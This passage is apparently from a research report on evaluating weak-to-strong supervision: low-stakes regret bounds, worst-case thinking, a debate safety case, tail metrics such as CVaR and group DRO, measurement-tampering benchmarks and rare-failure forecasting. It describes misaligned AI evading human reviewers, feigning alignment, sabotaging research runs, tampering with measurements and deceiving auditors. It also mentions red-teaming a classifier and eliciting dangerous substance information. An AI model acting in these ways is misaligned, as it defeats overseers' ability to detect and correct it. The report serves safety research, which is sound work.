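The limit on total harm grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions allow only 10 times as much total harm, or a tenth as much per decision. The harm from a decision includes its lasting consequences, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Christiano can therefore write the total loss as a sum of the harm from each decision, and continued training keeps this kind of sum down.

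Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. His argument is heuristic, and he says contrary experiments could change his mind.

The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining has any effect. For the assistant, it is $50,000. A deployment can stop being low-stakes just by growing. If the same assistant answered 10 million questions a day, ρk would be $50 million, even though no single answer would matter more.

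The bound also assumes a perfect training objective, and weak supervision doesn't provide one. If the supervisor can't tell that the answers about the new product are wrong, retraining on its labels won't correct them, and the loss of $1,000 a day becomes $365,000 a year. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a bound that allows for this. If the system would still be wrong on a share ε′ of decisions after training, the limit becomes a multiple of:

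ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average harm per decision never falls to zero. Even when stakes are low, errors on inputs the supervisor cannot judge are tolerable only if the total harm they cause stays acceptable.

Small errors can also add up to serious harm, even in a low-stakes setting, where sudden disasters are ruled out. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand the steps.

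### When one error is enough

If one decision could destroy everything at stake, ρ is as large as the total value, and the bound gives no assurance, because no system could lose more than that anyway. Christiano says little in his post about this half of the problem, which he calls "handling catastrophes", except that researchers don't yet know quite how to formulate it.

In a high-stakes setting, the important number is the chance of at least one failure over the system's whole period of use. If each of n uses fails independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

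| Failure probability per use | 100 uses | 10,000 uses | 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Over 10,000 uses, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will more likely than not produce a disaster, while a rate of 1 in a million gives about a 1% chance of one. This difference hardly changes an average, and in section 2's example it would change PGR by only 0.0004. To keep the risk at 1% over a million uses, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million.

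Real failures often aren't independent. If they always came in batches of 100, a system with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of any failure in 10,000 uses, but if it did fail, it would fail 100 times. Batches are better than scattered failures if a single failure is enough for disaster, but worse if people could have coped with failures one at a time.

### Inputs that something selects

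The table also applies only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Computer security specialists don't assume this, because attackers choose their inputs. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in with an address where the company could send the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

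MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of data and so has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from optimisation, meaning any process that systematically favours the inputs on which the program fails, whether or not there is an enemy.

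RLHF favours whatever responses the reward model scores highly, including any it overrates. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one response in a million. A test on 10,000 ordinary responses would probably contain none of these. A search through 10 million candidates would find about 10, and if they score higher than every good response, the search will pick one of them every time. Burns and colleagues couldn't have seen this problem in their reward modelling experiments, because they never trained an assistant against the reward models.

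A system might also select the inputs itself. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) gives the example of 10 clever people checking a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers. The AI would probably find a harmful action that all of them miss. It doesn't help that only a tiny fraction of possible actions are harmful, because the AI is looking for them.

But Shlegeris also warns against treating every risk this way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, doesn't search for dangerous models. If it could produce either a safe or a dangerous model, the risk depends on how often it produces a dangerous one, and showing that dangerous models exist proves little. How often a weak-to-strong student fails in testing is therefore a fair guide to its errors on inputs that arrive by chance, but a poor one when an attacker, a search or the student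 itself affects which inputs arrive.

Unlikely problems can also matter when there are many of them. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist joining the people who label the training data, and guesses that there are perhaps 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%.

### Relying on fewer assumptions

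A programmer who expects attackers might encrypt the file that contains everyone's passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. MIRI's dialogue calls this ordinary paranoia. The programmer could then encrypt that key with a second hidden key, and so on up to seven keys. But an attacker who has found two keys can probably read the whole disk, so the other five add little protection.

Someone with what Schneier calls the security mindset would instead store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't turn back into the password. An attacker who steals the file then doesn't get the passwords, so the programmer doesn't have to assume that the file is unreadable, although hiding it is still worthwhile as a second line of defence.

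Training a student to make fewer errors helps, but the system's safety still depends on nobody finding the errors that remain. A developer could reduce that dependence by, for example, letting the student use new capabilities only after a person has approved them, which is one of Yudkowsky's suggestions for advanced AI.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report behind section 3's human-simulator worry, uses "worst case" in a different sense. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by searching for plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Some of these plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the search may favour the cases that people misjudge. The aim is to train a model to report what it knows about such tampering. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a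 plausible situation in which it would fail. If the second succeeds, the strategy is considered inadequate, however unlikely the situation is.

These situations are different ways a model might work internally, such as different ways of representing the world, not different inputs. A strategy could therefore pass a very large test on one model and still fail this standard because it wouldn't work on another. In a more ordinary example from Section 5, a method that worked well on a small model had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

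### A safety case that allows some errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one that deliberately allows some errors. It relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge's verdict determines their rewards. Debate is meant to make honest answers the best strategy, even on questions the judge couldn't have answered alone.

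The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It makes four claims: the agent has learned to debate well, debating well makes it correct all but a small share of the time, continued training keeps that share small during use, and errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The fourth claim depends on low stakes.

Much of the sketch describes how to create those low stakes. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They examine the paper through further debates and use it only if it passes every time.

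Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a hostile and highly competent system had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. Safety then depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, or about 10 per run. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and the errors are independent, a given run has about a one in four million chance of reaching 30. But if the 0.1% limit applied only to the average over 100 runs, the agent could take 1,000 bad actions in total, enough to sabotage 33 runs if it behaved perfectly in the other 67. The developers therefore need a limit that holds within each run. The sketch also requires the runs to be isolated so that errors can't build up from one to the next. Training during use could, according to the sketch, make the agent capable of doing the same damage with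 fewer actions.

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, since a few errors are enough for disaster. The third fails too, because retraining after a mistake comes too late. The developer would need some other assurance that the agent won't behave differently in use than in training, for example because it was only pretending to be aligned.

Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument in two ways. The first is to apply something like the continued training to actions the agent is considering, before it carries any of them out. They expect this to help with the third claim but not to fully establish the fourth. Second, they hope evidence gathered for the low-stakes argument might apply more broadly. For instance, a method for discovering when a model holds back in training might also reveal situations in which it would misbehave, and people might make fewer mistakes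 in judging the most serious errors. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" in these ideas, and they don't think a developer could make even the low-stakes argument strong with current techniques.

The suggestion about serious errors is plausible where the danger is obvious. A reviewer will probably look harder at a command that deletes a database than at one that renames a file. The suggestion is less plausible for errors that are serious because nobody recognises them, which are the ones a supervisor-blind student would repeat.

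### When the evidence shares a flaw

A developer who can't rely on one test might combine many. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which shares three authors with the debate sketch, argues that this could produce false confidence even if every individual result is correct. Its example is 10 research papers, each with evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but the real risk is much higher if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave.

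Suppose each of 10 papers has a 30% chance of missing a system that is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 10 miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose each paper's 30% includes a 5% chance that an assumption they all share is false, which would make every paper miss the system. The chance that all 10 miss it is then about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would hardly lower that chance.

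The shared flaw may come from AI researchers with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, or a common research method. The paper predicts that all three sources will get harder to trace as AI systems produce more of the research. It also predicts that the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to catch, because training on human approval removes the errors people notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one could be a misaligned system already in use.

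The paper suggests borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Selecting a few key papers would simplify the map, but if an AI system chose them, people would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

Scores from many weak-to-strong experiments can have the same problem. The 22 NLP datasets in the OpenAI experiments differ in subject, but they share the two weaknesses from section 1: supervisors that are hard to imitate and pretraining leakage. If either matters as much as Burns and colleagues fear, it affects all 22 results together.

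### Applying the arguments to PGR

None of these works criticises PGR for hiding rare failures. Schneier, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shlegeris all wrote before Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions PGR only as an example of a measure that people designed and AI agents now optimise. It warns about a later stage, when agents design the measures themselves and any hidden flaw spreads to all the research that uses them.

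Applying the arguments to PGR is therefore an inference. The part about rare errors is secure, because the algebra in section 2 shows that PGR gives rare cases little weight however high the stakes. The part about selection is less certain, because it depends on how strongly an attacker or a search would favour a particular student's errors, which a PGR experiment on a fixed test set does not measure.

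### The case for averages

One reason to keep using averages is that researchers can measure and improve them. With 10,000 test questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of only 0.3 points, so researchers can quickly see a new method's effect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* itself attributes fast feedback in capabilities research to targets that are easy to measure. Section 5's agents progressed so quickly because they had a number to improve, and nobody could have run that search with "no plausible way to fail" as the target.

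This is a good argument for using PGR to choose between training methods, but a weaker one for trusting the resulting student. A better average reduces the total number of errors, and in section 4's experiments it usually came with better accuracy on the worst group. But when something searches for errors, even a reduced number may be too many. If the search through 10 million responses found one overrated response instead of 10, it would still pick that one.

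Defenders of averages can also point out that nobody knows how to give worst-case guarantees for current neural networks. Christiano concedes much of this in *My research methodology* (2021), where he says that worst-case alignment may be impossible and puts the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. Even if one is found, he expects it to be supported by convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break it, not by a proof. He also thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight will come and that only experiments will matter.

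If a guarantee is impossible, demanding one before any deployment amounts to banning deployment. However, Christiano wants only to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. A model could meet that standard and still get many questions wrong. An average is no more informative about rare errors when a guarantee is unavailable. But a developer without a guarantee can still limit the harm an error can do, as the isolated datacentre does in the debate sketch, or measure the tail as far as the data allow.

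The last reply is that many uses are low-stakes, and even Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning for ordinary software. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), his fictional security expert says that fixing bugs as they appear is probably the best use of limited resources if the software can't destroy anything important. Her examples are products that don't handle money or valuable data, aren't connected to the internet and can't injure anyone. Most AI assistants wouldn't meet all of these conditions, but the same reasoning applies to tasks such as suggesting titles for a document.

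Even deliberately chosen errors can be tolerable when the stakes are low. A reader with experience of fraud prevention, commenting on the same dialogue, pointed out that big companies lose money to fraud every year and accept it because the losses are a tiny share of their costs. Losses 100 times larger would ruin them but seem unlikely. The companies are betting that the number and power of fraudsters won't suddenly increase. The same bet is riskier with an AI system whose own abilities, or those of the systems attacking it, are growing quickly.

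A good average is enough for a particular use if someone has checked that the supervisor would notice failures, and that the system couldn't do too much damage before then. This argument is hardest to apply to the systems that weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for. Buhl and colleagues say the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think it could hold for earlier systems under careful conditions, and that developers might use those systems to do the alignment research that the later ones will need.

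## What can a labelled test set show besides the average?

An experimenter who has calculated PGR already has the correct answer to every test question and the answers that the supervisor, student and ceiling gave. They can calculate several other measures from these answers alone. Others also require a list of slices or an estimate of how much harm each error would do.

### The lowest slice

One option is to calculate PGR on each slice and report the lowest value:

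lowest slice PGR = minimum over slices of (a − w) / (c − w)

As in section 2, w, a and c are the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling on the slice. In that section's worked example, the minimum is 0.80 for Student A and −1.11 for Student B.

The slice with the lowest PGR can have a lower error rate than other slices. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 88%, 87% and 90% on questions about tax, and 20%, 40% and 90% on questions about drug doses. PGR is lower on tax (−50%) than on drug doses (29%), even though the student gets 13% of the tax questions wrong and 60% of the drug questions wrong. Worst-group accuracy would identify the drug questions as the worst slice, but it couldn't show whether better labels would have helped, because the ceiling might have scored 40% too. Listing all three accuracies for each slice shows both how often the student fails and how much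 better the ceiling does.

Small slices give noisy results. If a student is 90% accurate on a slice of 100 questions, the standard error is 3 points of accuracy, or 30 points of slice PGR if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point of accuracy takes 900 questions. If the slice makes up 1% of ordinary inputs, the experimenter would have to draw about 90,000 inputs at random to find that many. Collecting extra examples of the rare slice and giving them less weight in the overall average usually takes less work.

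The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. Suppose a test has 20 slices of 100 questions each, and a student's true accuracy is 90% on every slice. The lowest slice will score about 84% on average, and a reader might conclude that the student has a weak spot. On fresh questions from that slice, the student would usually score about 90%.

Choosing slices after seeing the errors makes this worse. If someone searches 1,000 unrelated properties, each shared by 100 questions, the worst slice will score about 79% by chance alone. A developer who wants a good result can also hide a bad slice by merging it into a larger one. Choosing the slices before the test prevents both problems, but it would miss groups that nobody thought of, like the hidden ones in section 2's medical images. The experimenter can still search for those if a second labelled set is available to check the results.

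### Mistakes corrected and correct answers spoiled

Section 2 showed that a student's gain is the difference between the mistakes it corrects and the new ones it makes. An experimenter can report each as a share of the questions where it could have happened:

share corrected = supervisor mistakes the student gets right / all supervisor mistakes

share spoiled = correct supervisor answers the student gets wrong / all correct supervisor answers

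In the worked example, the supervisor gets 7,000 questions right and 3,000 wrong. A student that fixes 2,400 of those mistakes and makes 400 new ones has corrected 80% of the supervisor's wrong answers and spoiled 5.7% of its right ones. A student that fixes 2,000 and makes no new mistakes has corrected 67% and spoiled none. Both students have a PGR of 0.80. On yes-or-no tasks, the agreement rates that Burns and colleagues plotted contain the same information.

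These shares require no ceiling model or list of slices, but like PGR they can hide a failure on one topic unless the experimenter also calculates them for each slice. On the high-stakes slice, Student B corrected none of the supervisor's 50 mistakes and gave wrong answers to all 50 questions the supervisor got right.

A newer measure, "blind-spot deception", uses the confidence of both models. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) define it in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* for tests where a model must prefer the better of two responses. It is the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. They convert each model's preference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference and higher numbers favour the better response. With their main setting, the student is confidently wrong if its number is below 0.25,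 and the supervisor is unsure if its number is between 0.25 and 0.75.

In one experiment, Llama-family models were trained on two datasets of preferences about harmlessness. The supervisor learned either by imitating preferred responses or through RLHF, and the student learned either by imitation or through a version of RLHF that used the supervisor's preferences instead of people's. Across the eight combinations of method and dataset, the score ranged from 0.2% to 46%. On one dataset it was highest when both models learned by reinforcement, but on the other it was highest when the supervisor learned by imitation.

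The score rose with the standard deviation of the student's confidence, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.30. The rank correlation was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. Osooli and colleagues suggest that a wide spread could serve as an early warning, though they call the evidence exploratory. Part of the correlation is probably automatic, because when the student's confidence values cluster near 0.5, few can fall below 0.25.

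The measure also deliberately excludes mistakes that both models make confidently. This leaves out an important kind of blind spot, because a supervisor that shares a common misconception may be confidently wrong. Because the score is a share of the student's errors, it can also fall when the student gets worse. A student with 5 qualifying errors out of 10 total errors scores 50%, while one with 100 out of 1,000 scores 10%. Evaluations should therefore report the number of qualifying errors alongside the share.

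### Weighting errors by cost

If errors differ in how much harm they do, the experimenter can give each one a cost and average over all n test questions:

average cost = (sum of the costs of all errors) / n

Replacing accuracy with average weighted error gives a weighted PGR, which is the reduction in weighted error from supervisor to student divided by the reduction from supervisor to ceiling. With section 2's figures, where a high-stakes error counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted PGR is 0.88 for Student A and −1.01 for Student B.

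The harm from an error can depend on the kind of error as well as the question. Calling an unsafe program safe may harm a hospital far more than calling a safe one unsafe, but both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

Someone has to choose these weights, and the developer has an interest in choosing low ones for the errors its own model makes. The people who would suffer the harm might choose very differently. Some conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. Student B does more damage than Student A whenever a high-stakes error is more harmful than an ordinary one, but it does more damage than its supervisor only if a high-stakes error is more than 41 times as harmful. If a developer publishes the number of errors at each level of stakes, readers can apply their own weights and find such thresholds.

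Cost weighting also makes the result noisier, because a few errors determine most of the total. Student A makes 10 high-stakes errors, give or take 3, and those 3 errors would change its total cost by about 27%. The standard error of its ordinary error count is only about 3%. Cost weighting also can't reveal a harm that nobody has recognised, since an error that causes it would get the ordinary cost.

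### The average over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, seems to avoid the need to define slices. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 10% and 10,000 test questions, the experimenter averages the 1,000 highest losses.

When answers are simply right or wrong, this adds nothing to the average. Each error has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0, so the errors fill the worst 1,000 places first. A student with 500 errors has a CVaR of 500/1,000, or 50%. A student with 1,000 or more has a CVaR of 100%. In general:

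CVaR = min(1, error rate / α)

Students A and B are both wrong on 10% of the questions, so at α = 10% both score 100%. Every student with 90% accuracy gets this score, though a reader who didn't know the formula might mistake it for a sign of disastrous weakness.

If the students' error rates are all below α, CVaR ranks them exactly as accuracy does. If the error rates are all above α, CVaR is 100% for every student and can't rank them, as *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves a similar result for a broader family of worst-case measures. A developer who chose training settings by one of these measures, with right-or-wrong scoring, would choose the settings that gave the lowest average error.

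CVaR is also the worst average loss over every possible group that makes up at least α of the test. These groups can include one made up only of the student's errors. The student fails completely on that group, whether the errors share a topic or have nothing in common, so CVaR doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a particular kind of question. Its formula is the same limit that section 2 gave for how badly a student of known accuracy could do on a slice.

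CVaR becomes informative when losses vary in size. Suppose two students each answer 10,000 questions. One makes 1,000 errors that cost $10 each, and the other makes 10 errors that cost $1,000 each, so both have an average cost of $1 per question. At α = 1%, which covers the worst 100 questions, the first student's CVaR is $10 and the second's is $100, because the second student's harm is more concentrated. At α = 10%, both have a CVaR of $10. As *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes in one of its proofs, when the share of cases with any loss is below α, CVaR equals the average loss divided by α. For a very accurate student, α must therefore be very small, and the result will depend on a handful of test questions.

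Randomness can also produce graded losses. Zhai and colleagues describe five models, each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong on the same question. If a system picks one of the five at random for each question, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 20% on every question. The system's average accuracy is still 90%, but its CVaR at α = 10% is 20%, compared with 100% for any single model.

The same idea could apply to a language model that gives different answers when asked the same question again. A student that is always wrong on a tenth of the questions has a CVaR of 100% at α = 10%, while one that is wrong a tenth of the time on every question has a CVaR of 10%. Asking again might expose the second student's errors but not the first's. Measuring CVaR takes many answers per question, because with only 10 answers each, some questions would look bad by chance and the second student's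 CVaR would appear to be about 28%.

### Training for the worst known group

The other way to make a worst-case measure informative is to restrict the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO chooses the model that minimises:

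maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

This also protects against any change in how common the groups are, because no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group.

They tested it on Waterbirds, on celebrity photographs in which the model had to recognise blond hair, and on MultiNLI, in which the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Fewer than 1% of the celebrity photographs showed blond men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" often accompanied contradictions, so the rare groups included sentence pairs that had such a word but no contradiction. The table shows test accuracy when the team stopped training early.

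| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity photographs | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most 3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by between 12 and 79 points. These averages weight each group by how common it is, unlike the balanced averages in section 4, and they barely reflected the failures on the worst group.

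Early stopping mattered because large networks can memorise their training data. When the team trained for longer with ordinary settings, accuracy on the worst group's training examples was almost perfect with either method, but on new examples it was only 41% for the celebrity photographs. A developer therefore has to measure accuracy on the worst group with examples the model hasn't seen, especially when the group is small. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

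Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO with correct labels and a known group for every training example. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from the supervisor, so group DRO could make a blind spot worse. If the student resisted the supervisor's errors on one topic, that topic would have the highest loss against the weak labels, and the method would push the student to copy those errors. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they added minority examples under a biased supervisor. Worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled test data doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to borrow from Sagawa and colleagues than their training objective.

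### Cases where the measurements are fooled

Another approach is to build the test from the supervisor's blind spots. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who judges an AI system's work by several measurements, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. Measurement tampering happens when the system makes the measurements look good without achieving the result. Detecting it is a special case of the weak-to-strong problem where the supervisor would have enough information if nothing had interfered with the measurements.

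In one of the four datasets, each example is a short program in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there, but the program may have altered them. In another, the model must judge whether a function is correct, and the measurements are test results. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead, and it would still pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The third dataset consists of stories in which an AI may deceive an auditor about its profits, and the fourth consists of artificial puzzles about edited text.

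Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes aren't. The model learns to predict the measurements on both. The detection method then has to tell real positives from fake positives in the untrusted part. The measurements all look good in both cases, but the result is good only in real positives. The method isn't given the correct answers for the untrusted part because the experimenters keep those answers for testing.

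The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In the diamond training data, fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted examples. A model that reproduced the measurements would be right about 90% of the time on those examples, but could not tell real positives from fake ones. To make the score less noisy, the team raised the share of fake positives in the diamond and function test sets to 40%.

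Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. One of the most reliable methods trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, since those probably involved failed tampering. The probe learned to recognise signs of tampering in the model's activations and was then applied to cases where the measurements all agreed. It did best on the stories and also beat the simple baselines on the text puzzles. No method clearly improved on the baselines for function correctness. Some baselines did worse than guessing on the stories, which means they tended to rate the fakes more highly than the real cases.

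Roger and colleagues describe their best results inconsistently. In their results section, they write that on the diamonds and the stories, no method came close to a probe trained on correct answers, but in their discussion they write that some methods almost matched it on both. They are clearer about the limits of their experiments, noting that the datasets are simple and that nothing was trying to evade detection. Other researchers seem to have made little use of the benchmark just after its release, so it is hard to say whether newer methods do better.

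This test directly measures performance on supervisor-blind inputs, but its score is still an average. Suppose one type of tampering makes up 5% of the fakes. A method that rated that type above all the real positives but separated every other example perfectly would still score 0.95. The score also depends on the answer key. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the answers treated as correct, so if it misunderstood a story, the error could affect both.

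### What researchers report

Most of these measures come from outside weak-to-strong research. Worst-group accuracy, group DRO and CVaR come from the wider study of robust machine learning, and cost weighting is older still. Researchers designed the split agreement rates, the deception score in section 3 and Osooli and colleagues' measure specifically for weak supervisors and strong students.

Recent weak-to-strong papers differ in how much they report beyond the average. Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* breaks down results by dataset and type of image corruption. Shi and colleagues rely on accuracy and PGR, and Dong and colleagues add only the outperforming ratio to those two measures.

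Reporting accuracy by slice or the shares corrected and spoiled would take little extra work for most of these experiments. Cost-weighted error and an informative CVaR would take more, because common test sets such as SciQ and chess puzzles don't include estimates of the harm each wrong answer would do.

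## How can failures too rare for a test set be estimated?

The measures in section 7 all describe errors that occur in the test. If a dangerous failure is too rare to appear in the test, none of them, including conditional value at risk, can distinguish a student that will eventually fail from one that never will.

A test set with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. If a student fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which allows about 300 failures in a million uses. The high-stakes example in section 6 needed a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million, and confirming that by sampling would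 take about 300 million tests without a failure.

A test with no failures also does little to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. A student that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, and a student that fails once in 10 million uses has a 99.9% chance. Over a million uses, the first would average 10 failures and the second would probably have none.

The limit of 3/n applies only if the test inputs resemble those in use and the trials are independent. Suppose 10,000 questions come from 100 templates, and the student gets either all the questions from a template right or all of them wrong. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and the limit is 3%. The limit also covers only the failures that the person checking the answers would notice. If the checker recognises one failure in ten, the true rate could be ten times the limit. On supervisor-blind inputs, a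 checker who knows no more than the supervisor might recognise none, and a test with no recorded failures would give no limit.

### Searching for a failure

A developer can search for a rare failure and record how long it takes to find one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, was meant to block any new sentence in which a character was injured. The team treated every injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

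The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to detect, and the team trained new versions on those examples and GPT-3's paraphrases of them. The team also gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

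The team set the classifier to block any sentence to which it assigned even a 0.2% chance of an injury. This strict threshold blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but people rated the filtered sentences about as highly as unfiltered ones.

At least two people labelled each of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of these injuries. The version with no attack training and the version with the most both missed two, so the test couldn't show whether attack training made any difference on ordinary stories.

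Search times did show a difference. The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find an injury the classifier would miss.

| | Before attack training | After all attack training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attack training roughly doubled the time either way, although the 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

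However, the time it takes to find a failure doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. One that takes 26 minutes to find could occur once in a thousand uses or never. The time also depends on who is searching and what they are looking for. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that somebody had died earlier. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence describing a character's instant, violent death. The classifier gave that sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

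The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of examples written with the tool, in which case the longer times would exaggerate its resistance to other attacks. Interviewed by Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He also gave a reason to use both measures. A model that behaved well in training but had other aims might misbehave only when given a clear sign that it was in real use, and a search could imitate that sign. Or it might fail at random, but so rarely that it would probably get through training without failing, and only very large samples could catch that.

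To run such a search on a weak-to-strong student, an experimenter would need a way to judge answers to newly written inputs, which a fixed answer key doesn't cover. This is often possible in today's experiments. A chess engine can evaluate any position, and people can check answers to everyday questions because they know more than the small models used as weak supervisors. The experimenter could give attackers equal time with the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, and compare how quickly they found serious errors in each.

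The method is harder to use in the situation these experiments imitate. Ziegler and colleagues assume that an overseer can recognise a catastrophe in any new example, even if checking every example in use would be impractical. Ziegler told Filan that he sees judging a system's outputs and avoiding rare failures as separate problems, and that the paper addresses the second. On a supervisor-blind input, however, an attacker could tell that the student and the supervisor disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

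### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that searching for failures can turn up some that are too rare to matter and miss others if the search covers the wrong inputs. They instead try to forecast failures from near misses among ordinary queries.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A test with one answer per query would probably record a refusal whether this probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Measuring the probability shows which queries are most likely to produce the bad behaviour.

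The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If 1 query in n scores above a given level, then:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

The developer measures the elicitation probabilities of, say, 1,000 queries, fits a and b to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to larger values of n. The simplified example in the table uses only two measurements to fit the line.

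| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

This model would almost certainly not fail in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each. But the worst of 100,000 queries would produce a failure about once in every 60 tries.

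Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance and tested them on Anthropic models from 2024. In most of the tests, they defined failure as producing one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate the probability of that sentence from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling.

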